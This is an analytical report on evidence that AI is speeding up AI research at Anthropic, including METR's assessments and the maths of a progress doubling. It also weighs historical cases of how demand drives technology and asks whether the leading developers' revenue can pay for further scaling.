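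METR reviewed the unredacted report and thought the call was closer. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

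The finding of no sustained doubling soon looked out of date. On 5 November, METR published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks inside the company. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates of the recent pace compared with the earlier one:

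| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

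Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

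In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the unreleased internal models makes it look like a continuing acceleration. Naam saw no acceleration when he wrote in September, but METR's results had not yet come out.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubling. But Zinner points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic clearly believes the loop is strengthening, but its announcement is partly a forecast.

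### What a doubling would require

Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She starts from the premise that effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra speed has to come from better algorithms.

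At the growth rates already given, effective compute rises 5 × 3.5 = 17.5-fold a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, a gain of 17.5 × 17.5, or about 306-fold. Training compute still contributes only a factor of 5, so algorithms must contribute a factor of about 61 instead of 3.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 3.3 times as fast, a little above Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Such a large gain is a reason to take METR's warnings about its baseline and index seriously.

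Researchers would need an even larger boost, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra calculates that if labour and experiments matter equally, AI would have to make labour 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so she guesses that the boost needed by now is about tenfold.

Most direct estimates of the boost are lower. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. In July, METR (2026) estimated that an eightfold rise in code output would give researchers who had previously spent half their time coding a boost of roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times, or less if some of the new code was just longer. In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier,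 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The October polls fit Cotra's calculation best but are also the weakest evidence. METR gave them little weight because staff put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company. Still, the boost may have grown since the summer as better models arrived. AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is much less certain how close it has come to doubling the company's progress.

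Speeding up research with AI also costs money. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily cost of AI use rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000 per researcher. Anthropic's training compute also kept growing during the period METR studied. METR's findings therefore suggest faster progress for a given growth in training compute, but they don't show that progress would continue if funders stopped paying for more compute.

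### Why rising inputs are hard to separate

Compute, staff and time have all increased together, so crediting past progress to any one of them, or to a mix of the three, fits the record equally well. These explanations lead to different forecasts only if one input starts growing at a different rate. The table assumes that growth in compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year while everything else continues as before.

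| Where past progress came from | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely from the passage of time | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half from time, half from compute | 7 months | About 9 months |
| Entirely from compute | 7 months | 14 months |

Seeing the difference would take years. After one year, the time horizons in the first and last rows would differ by a factor of only 1.8, while METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. After three years, they would differ by a factor of about six. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's six-week delay are much too short to reveal this difference.

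Comparing developers with different amounts of compute can mislead, because a developer with few chips can copy methods from one with many. A company could avoid this problem by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute for experiments and comparing how much each team improves its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI assistance, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

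The speed of progress alone is a poor test for a software feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. The clearest evidence would be a developer's models improving at a steady or rising rate for a year or more while its chips and human staff stayed constant.

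## What other technologies show about progress and demand

The effects of money and time on progress are easier to separate in some older technologies than in AI. Demand for those technologies changed because of wars, ageing populations and cancelled government programmes, which had little to do with how fast the technologies were improving.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a computer chip. Forecasters now use the name more broadly, for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

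cost = A × e^(−mt),

where A is the starting cost, t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. Demand does not appear in the formula.

Wright's law dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes. It makes cost depend on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B × Q^(−w),

where Q is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly production lowers cost. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. Under this law, cost stops falling when people stop buying.

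When production grows steadily, the two laws look the same. Suppose Q = Q₀ × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. Putting this into Wright's formula gives

cost = B × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with m = w × g. The laws give different forecasts only when demand changes. Suppose a product costs $100 today, each doubling of cumulative production cuts its cost by 20 percent, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. These are the costs ten years from now:

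| What buyers do | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Increase their purchases as before | $33 | $33 |
| Buy the same number each year as last year | $33 | $64 |
| Stop buying | $33 | $100 |

Flat sales still lower the cost under Wright's law, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. In almost every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, which explains why the results were so similar. Yearly production rarely fell much, so the data contain few examples of what happens to progress when demand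 falls sharply.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found much the same with 51 products and technologies. They showed that Wright's law can predict progress much better than Moore's law only if growth in production fluctuates a great deal, which it usually doesn't. They also cite research in which technologies improved significantly before anyone had much experience producing them, which Wright's law can't explain.

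A good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that buying lowers cost, because low prices also attract buyers. For example, cost might fall 10 percent a year for reasons unrelated to production, while sales grow 10 percent a year because the price is falling and another 10 percent because people are getting richer. Cost would then halve in the time cumulative production roughly quadrupled. Each doubling of cumulative production would appear to cut cost by about 30 percent, even though production had no effect on cost.

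### American military production in the Second World War

To avoid this problem, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied weapons and equipment made in the United States during the Second World War. The armed forces bought what the fighting required, largely regardless of price. Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so production did not simply grow with time.

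Ford began producing its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling despite this drop, roughly in line with the growth in the total number built.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer split the decline in cost into a steady trend over time and a part that depended on growth in cumulative production, which they call experience. They did this for three sets of data:

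| Data | Average decline per month | Share credited to time | Share left for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, in 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices for branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also attributes roughly half of the decline to experience, and therefore to demand. With an even split between experience and other causes, the $100 product would cost about $46 after ten years of flat sales and $57 after ten years with no sales.

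The average hides large differences between products. The result for contract prices is also fragile, since the effect of experience disappears once the analysis allows each branch its own time trend. Experience here stands for anything that grows with production, including research and new machinery, so the study can't show that workers learned by doing. The share credited to time also doesn't show what would happen if there were no demand anywhere, because some of those improvements may have come from other industries with their own customers.

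Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models. So the study is a better guide to how demand affects the cost of running an existing model than to how it affects the next model's capability.

### Whether bigger markets bring new inventions

Research on medicines comes closer to that second question. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American baby-boom generation to measure how market size affects drug development. As the generation aged, the market shrank for drugs taken mostly by the young and grew for those taken in middle age. They found that a 1 percent larger potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs.

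The effect seems implausibly large because potential market size reflects only the number and incomes of people in each age group. Actual sales rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales. Companies also seemed to respond to demographic changes 10 to 20 years in advance, which suggests that expected sales can lead companies to fund research long before customers buy anything.

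Later studies found weaker effects. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated that a 1 percent larger market led to only about 0.25 percent more new drugs. At that rate, doubling the market would produce 19 percent more drugs. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied an earlier stage, scientific research, and found no causal effect of market size in the ten years after Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans better drug coverage.

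All this suggests that demand affects which products companies develop more than it affects the underlying science. Acemoglu and Linn's result may also partly reflect companies moving researchers from one type of drug to another, which wouldn't increase the total amount of invention.

Economists have long disagreed about how much demand drives invention. According to *Pushes and pulls* (2013), a history of the subject, the idea that demand explains innovation emerged in the 1960s. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed the studies that supported this idea and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included influences that had little to do with markets. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that invention needs both buyers and technical opportunity. People wanted to fly for centuries, for example,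 but no one could build an aeroplane until engines were light enough.

Strong demand may coincide with fewer major inventions. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) found that inventors filed far fewer highly cited wind-power patents just as government policy was creating a market worth billions of dollars. The same could happen in AI if developers earn so much from improving current models that they neglect riskier research into new kinds of models.

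### When buyers leave a shared technology

General-purpose computer chips show how progress in a technology can slow while total demand for computing keeps growing. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe a cycle that worked for decades. Customers bought general-purpose chips, which can run any program, and the revenue paid for better ones, which attracted more customers. Specialised chips could be much faster at particular jobs, but few buyers wanted them because the next general-purpose chip would soon catch up.

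At their peak, universal processors improved by 48 percent a year, or about 50-fold in ten years. From 2008 to 2013 they improved by only 8 percent a year, or about twofold in ten years. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a buyer would need for the design costs to pay off:

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when universal processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve 8% a year |
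|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown therefore made specialised chips worthwhile for many more buyers. As those buyers switch, fewer remain to pay for improving universal processors, so progress slows further and more buyers switch. People with unusual or small-scale computing needs may be left with chips that barely improve.

Over the same period, the cost of a leading chip factory and its manufacturing process rose 13 percent a year, while the semiconductor market grew 5 percent. Manufacturers made up the difference partly by taking over the sales of competitors that dropped out. The number of companies making leading chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to 4 by 2014–16. This can't go on for long, because the last remaining manufacturer would have no competitors' sales to take over.

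AI developers could gain some time in the same way. If the cost of a new model tripled each year while revenue doubled, going from five equal developers to one would make up the difference for about four years. General AI models could also lose their heaviest users to specialised models, as universal processors did to specialised chips, though so far the rapid improvement of general models has discouraged this.

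AI benefited from the break-up of the chip market. Its developers moved to graphics processors, a type of specialised chip. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, almost the same as the peak rate for universal processors. Overall demand for computing can therefore stay strong while spending shifts to another kind of chip and the old kind stagnates.

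### What happened when AI lost its funding

AI has lost funding before. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council, which funded university research, that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He argued that methods that worked on small puzzles failed on real problems, where the number of possibilities grew too quickly. Britain then cut its support for AI research, and work continued at only a few universities there. Researchers elsewhere kept making progress. For example, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections.

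British funding for AI recovered in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plan to build a new generation of intelligent computers. The government restored the funding out of fear of a foreign competitor, before AI had proved useful to customers.

The next collapse began in the commercial market. In the early 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, after cheaper general-purpose computers caught up. The American military also cut its AI funding, and many expert systems proved expensive to maintain.

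Research continued through the 1990s on smaller budgets. Neural networks learned to read handwritten cheques, and speech recognition improved. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

AI recovered largely because of demand for other things. Personal computer buyers financed faster processors, internet users produced huge collections of text and pictures, and video game players paid for graphics chips. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto used two of these chips to train AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped start the current boom.

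The 1990s are therefore good evidence that AI can progress without many customers of its own, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without anyone buying computers.

### The Moon, supersonic airliners and nuclear power

Three other technologies lost support after they had been shown to work:

| Technology | What fell | What continued | What brought recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed lunar flight | NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975. The last crew left the Moon in 1972. | Satellites, robotic probes and crewed flights in Earth orbit | Cheaper rockets and rivalry with China revived interest, but nobody walked on the Moon for at least the next 50 years. |
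| Supersonic airliners | Congress stopped funding an American airliner in 1971. Concorde flew for only two airlines and retired in 2003. | Military supersonic flight and improvements to slower airliners | Private investors have funded new designs, and the American company Boom flew a supersonic test aircraft in 2025. |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Utilities placed no new orders for about 30 years after 1978. | Existing reactors kept running and became more reliable, while France and later China built new ones. | Federal loan guarantees and climate policy helped bring new orders, and data centres have recently added to demand. |

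Apollo depended on one customer, the American government, which had largely achieved its aim once astronauts landed on the Moon. The United States then lost the ability to repeat the landing, because NASA stopped making the Saturn V rocket and the workforce moved on. A later programme had to develop a new rocket. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who holds it can copy and run as long as they have suitable chips. A loss of funding could stop developers from building better models, but they could still use the ones they had.

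Concorde and nuclear power had paying customers, but those customers had cheaper alternatives. Most passengers were content to cross the Atlantic more slowly, and utilities could burn coal or gas. Airlines also faced rising fuel prices and bans on supersonic flight over land. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, while the cost of building reactors rose. American builders had gained experience by then, so the rising costs are a counterexample to Wright's law.

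These cases suggest that demand for AI won't necessarily rise with capability, since customers may be content with older models.

### What the telecoms crash left behind

In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Engineers also learned to send much more data through each strand, which added to the glut of capacity. Investment and share prices collapsed from 2000, and two of the biggest companies, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002.

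Internet use kept growing throughout the crash, and the fibre stayed in the ground. New owners bought networks for a small fraction of their construction cost. Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on its network, but a Singaporean company acquired 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million. The cheap capacity later helped carry online video and cloud computing, but that demand came too late for many of the people who had paid for the cables.

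A crash in AI would leave less behind, because chips lose their value much faster than fibre. If computing per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, a five-year-old chip provides only about a seventh as much computing for its purchase price as a new one. Buildings and power connections would last longer. Computing might also be unusually cheap for a few years, which could help researchers develop better methods even while nobody was paying for larger training runs.

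### Technologies that people declined

People have also held back technologies that seemed to offer large benefits. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives several cases in her essay on slowing AI. In one, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The people who stood to gain from a vaccine had little influence over the decision.

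Another of her cases is genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied, and work resumed soon after they agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

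These cases show that a large potential benefit doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. They are less useful for predicting whether AI developers would stop. Vaccine makers needed a regulator's permission to run trials, and the biologists of 1974 were a small community without billions in revenue at stake. Developers of general AI face stronger competition and can usually train a model without anyone's permission. The pause in genetic engineering also ended once researchers agreed on safeguards, as OpenAI's pauses did in 2026.

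### Which cases resemble AI now

AI's present finances look most like those of the telecoms boom, because private companies are again building capacity before they know how much customers will pay for it. If their revenue disappoints, AI use will probably keep growing while investment falls. The comparison would be weaker if AI companies could fund most of their construction from current sales.

General AI in the strict sense may resemble Apollo or Concorde more than today's chatbots do. Customers might pay for modest help with their work, while only governments and a few wealthy founders want more. Ordinary AI could then sell well even as progress toward general AI depended on a handful of people who might lose interest. The comparison is weaker if each step toward general AI also produces something customers want to buy, as it has so far.

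The AI winters look least like the present. In the 1990s, AI researchers needed so little computing power that they could wait for other industries to make it cheaper. AI developers now buy so many of the most advanced chips that their orders help pay for better ones. If they cut those orders sharply, the price of computing would probably fall more slowly than it did in the 1990s, unless another large group of buyers took their place.

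## Can revenue pay for the next rounds of scaling?

How soon revenue catches up with construction will mainly determine whether the AI boom ends as the telecoms boom did. Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge this from leaks, interviews and the big technology companies' financial accounts. Anthropic then filed to go public, and its filing details the income and obligations of one leading developer. OpenAI is still private, so many of its figures come from anonymous sources in the press.

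### What customers pay the leading developers

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion (press reports) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion (press reports) |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Run rate, end of September | $71 billion | Close to $50 billion |
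| Latest run rate | $81 billion, end of October | $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) |
| Spending commitments | $900.9 billion | About $750 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly results come from its 2 November filing, as described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives the run rates and commitments from a later version. OpenAI's quarterly results come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on press reports about a presentation to investors. OpenAI's November run rate comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Friar gave the September figure herself in an interview.

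In late September, Axios had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Friar's figure fits the quarterly results better. Revenue of $10 billion in three months is an annual rate of $40 billion, and if revenue was growing steadily at 50 percent a quarter, that rate would have reached about $49 billion by the end of September.

The two companies' revenues then diverged. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat for two months and ended November nearly 20 percent below its forecast. Sales had surged with GPT-6 in September, and people familiar with the matter blamed the later slowdown on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. This supports Friar's claim that better models bring in revenue, but it also means a developer can pay for a new model that brings in little.

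Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It didn't slow further in October, when the run rate rose 14 percent, a pace that compounds to 48 percent over three months.

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing rented at short notice costs far more than capacity ordered years ahead, so Anthropic probably needed more than it had planned for, though some of it may have been for research.

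Customers already pay for most of Anthropic's development work. In the first half of 2026, serving paying users took about $2.4 billion of its computing bill, and staff, marketing and other costs came to about $8 billion. After those costs, $5.8 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue was left, enough to cover about 90 percent of the rest of its computing bill.

### What the developers have promised to spend

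Even if revenue from customers covers nearly all of the present round of scaling, it may not cover the next. Anthropic has commitments of $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and some payments run to 2045. About $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. If that sum includes the $70.7 billion, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

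Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, $117 billion of computing would correspond to $243 billion of revenue, three times October's run rate. If revenue doubled each year, it would reach that level about 19 months after October.

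Anthropic risks losing customers while it is still bound by infrastructure contracts. Usage-based sales made up 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers have made no long-term commitment, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent, by value, of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts that Tully examined.

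If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year while computing cost $117 billion and everything else cost $20 billion (roughly the second quarter's rate), it would lose $56 billion a year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised $107.3 billion from its listing and a private share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and only a small part of that went to existing shareholders. Together, these sums would cover the losses for more than four years. So if revenue stalled, Anthropic would probably stop ordering more computing well before it went bankrupt.

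OpenAI's finances are tighter. Its $750 billion of commitments through the end of the decade average more than $180 billion a year from December 2026. To cover them with four years of revenue, OpenAI would have to increase revenue by about 60 percent a year from $50 billion. If it also spent the $130 billion it held at the end of September, growth of about 50 percent a year would be enough. Either way, nothing would be left for staff or marketing.

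Even then, the commitments wouldn't sustain the old rate of growth for long. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on leaked accounts that the *Financial Times* verified, puts OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft at $17.2 billion. If that was roughly its computing bill and the bill tripled each year, it would reach $155 billion in 2027 and $464 billion in 2028. Those two years would use up $619 billion. OpenAI could meet all its commitments and still have to slow down sharply after 2028, about when Nesov expects money to run short.

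### The sell-off of late October

Larger companies own most of the data centres. Their results caused a sharp fall in share prices, although demand for their cloud services was strong. Google Cloud's revenue doubled and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent to $46 billion.

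But three of the companies were spending money faster than it came in. Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* reports that Amazon's free cash flow for the quarter was about −$35 billion, down from $430 million a year earlier. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, and Meta's was also negative. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

The older businesses that help fund AI were growing more slowly. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19 percent in March to 12 percent in September, and revenue from Amazon's online stores rose only 2 percent. Investors worried that AI answers would draw people away from Google's search advertising. If they are right, Alphabet's spending on AI could reduce the advertising revenue that helps fund it.

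Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record on 29 October. The next day the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 3.5 percent, bringing its loss for the month to 6.7 percent. Factors other than AI spending contributed to these declines. Intel lost 29 percent of its value after a weak forecast, which it blamed on the personal computer market and problems in its factories. Alphabet's profit missed expectations partly because the company lost $8.7 billion on investments in other companies.

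Lenders also became more cautious. A credit default swap works like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. By the end of October, insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt for five years cost about $84,000 a year. The same cover for Broadcom, the guarantor in Anthropic's chip deal, cost $175,400 a year, its highest closing price ever.

Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, fell more than 30 percent in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Their financial problems could also affect a developer with plenty of cash. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $86 billion to renting Nvidia chips through such companies. Anthropic warned investors that capacity might arrive late, or not at all, if its suppliers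 couldn't borrow.

Three weeks later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the 825 million it had planned, at a price above its original range. The shares briefly fell below that price before rising 45 percent above it. OpenAI, by contrast, cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it had sought. Investors were still funding AI companies, but they had become more selective about which ones.

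### Whether the boom is near its peak

Christopher Wood of the brokerage Jefferies thinks the investment cycle may end sooner than most people expect. He points to rising borrowing costs, negative cash flow and the size of the boom. American investment in software and information processing reached 5.35 percent of GDP in September, above the dot-com peak of 4.46 percent in December 2000. A record share shows how far the economy would have to adjust if investment fell, but not when it will fall.

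Some investors had reached a similar view by July. In *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026), fund managers describe selling shares in chipmakers and buying shares in the cloud companies, which would have more cash left if they slowed construction. The article also cites a calculation by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that investors' orders for technology companies' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice the amount by July.

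The market strategist Ed Yardeni expects spending to hold. He thinks the largest companies are strong enough to keep borrowing, and that shortages of money and power will prevent the worst overbuilding (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). TechCentral.ie reported that the analyst Dan Ives expects revenue to begin justifying the spending in 2027.

Most of these people have a financial interest in the views they give. Fund managers who have sold chipmakers gain if others sell too, and one manager in Masoni's article had bought options that pay out when chip shares fall. Yardeni advises investors and called further falls possible "buying opportunities". Jefferies suggests healthcare as a more sustainable investment, and brokerages earn fees when clients move their money. The strongest evidence on either side is what companies and lenders do with their own money.

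The two sides also disagree less about spending than their headlines suggest:

| Source of the estimate | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Largest cloud companies | $673 billion | $841 billion | $892 billion in 2028 |
| Analysts cited by TechCentral.ie, October | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | Over $700 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Estimate cited by Jefferies | The same four | Not given | Over $1.04 trillion | Not given |
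| Projection cited by Ma, October | The same four and Oracle | Nearly $800 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion a year through 2030 |

UBS put spending growth in 2026 at 76 percent, which implies spending of about $380 billion in 2025. It expected growth to slow to 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028. The projection in Ma's article, which accompanies the optimistic case, has no growth after 2027.

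If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing every year, a 76 percent increase in spending buys about 2.6 times as much new computing as the year before. A 25 percent increase buys 1.9 times as much, and flat spending buys 1.5 times as much. So even without a crash, the industry's purchases of computing would grow much more slowly by 2028. A leading developer could still expand its computing faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips.

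### How much revenue the equipment needs

We can estimate how much customers would have to pay to make the spending worthwhile. Suppose companies buy $700 billion of equipment in one year, use it for five years and want a return of 10 percent. Suppose also that they keep 60 percent of revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. This 60 percent is their margin before depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of equipment over its life.

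1. Spreading $700 billion over five years costs $140 billion a year.
2. A return of 10 percent on $700 billion adds $70 billion.
3. The equipment must therefore earn $210 billion a year after running costs.
4. At a margin of 60 percent, that takes $210 billion ÷ 0.6 = $350 billion of revenue a year.

More generally,

revenue needed each year = K × (1/L + r) ÷ m,

where K is the price of the equipment, L its life in years, r the return and m the margin. The answer changes a great deal with the lifetime and the margin:

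| Life of the equipment | Margin of 40% | Margin of 60% | Margin of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $758 billion | $506 billion | $404 billion |
| 5 years | $525 billion | $350 billion | $280 billion |
| 8 years | $394 billion | $263 billion | $210 billion |

The formula slightly overstates the need because it includes a return on the full price every year, even after the owners have recovered part of their money. Counting the return only on the money not yet recovered lowers the need from $350 billion to about $308 billion. Buildings also outlast chips. If a fifth of the money bought buildings that last 20 years, the original formula would give $315 billion.

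A margin of 60 percent doesn't look like too optimistic an assumption for a cloud company. In the example, the owners keep 20 percent of revenue after depreciation, whereas Google Cloud kept 36 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The assumed lifetime of the chips is more doubtful, because chips lose value so quickly.

If five companies spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in each of the next four years, they will have bought $4.8 trillion of equipment by the end of 2030. On the same assumptions, that equipment would require about $2.4 trillion of revenue a year, close to 5 percent of the world's wage bill. AI would have to do a substantial amount of the work people now do, or make people much more productive.

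### Counting each dollar once

Any comparison of these figures with actual revenue has to avoid counting the same money twice. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.1 billion from customers and paid Microsoft $17.2 billion. Adding the two would give $30.3 billion of AI revenue, more than double what OpenAI's customers paid. Investors and earlier savings covered the rest of OpenAI's costs.

There are two consistent ways to count revenue. The first adds up what the owners of the equipment receive and applies their margin, as in the example. This shows whether the cloud companies are recovering their costs, but some of the money comes from investors in AI developers. The second counts only what final customers pay, so the margin must account for costs across the whole chain, including the developers' staff and marketing.

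Anthropic's second quarter gives a rough idea of that margin. The company spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing and 43 percent on other costs. If its suppliers spend 40 percent of what they receive on running costs, those running costs equal 19 percent of Anthropic's revenue (0.4 × 48). Subtracting them and Anthropic's other costs leaves 38 percent to pay for equipment and provide a return to its owners. At this margin, $700 billion of equipment requires about $550 billion a year from final customers, not $350 billion.

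Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of that. This comparison overstates the gap, because much of the equipment wasn't running yet and some of it serves other purposes, such as Meta's advertising or ordinary cloud storage. Google and Microsoft also sell AI products. Still, revenue would have to grow several times over to pay for 2026's purchases, and 2027's purchases would add to the cost.

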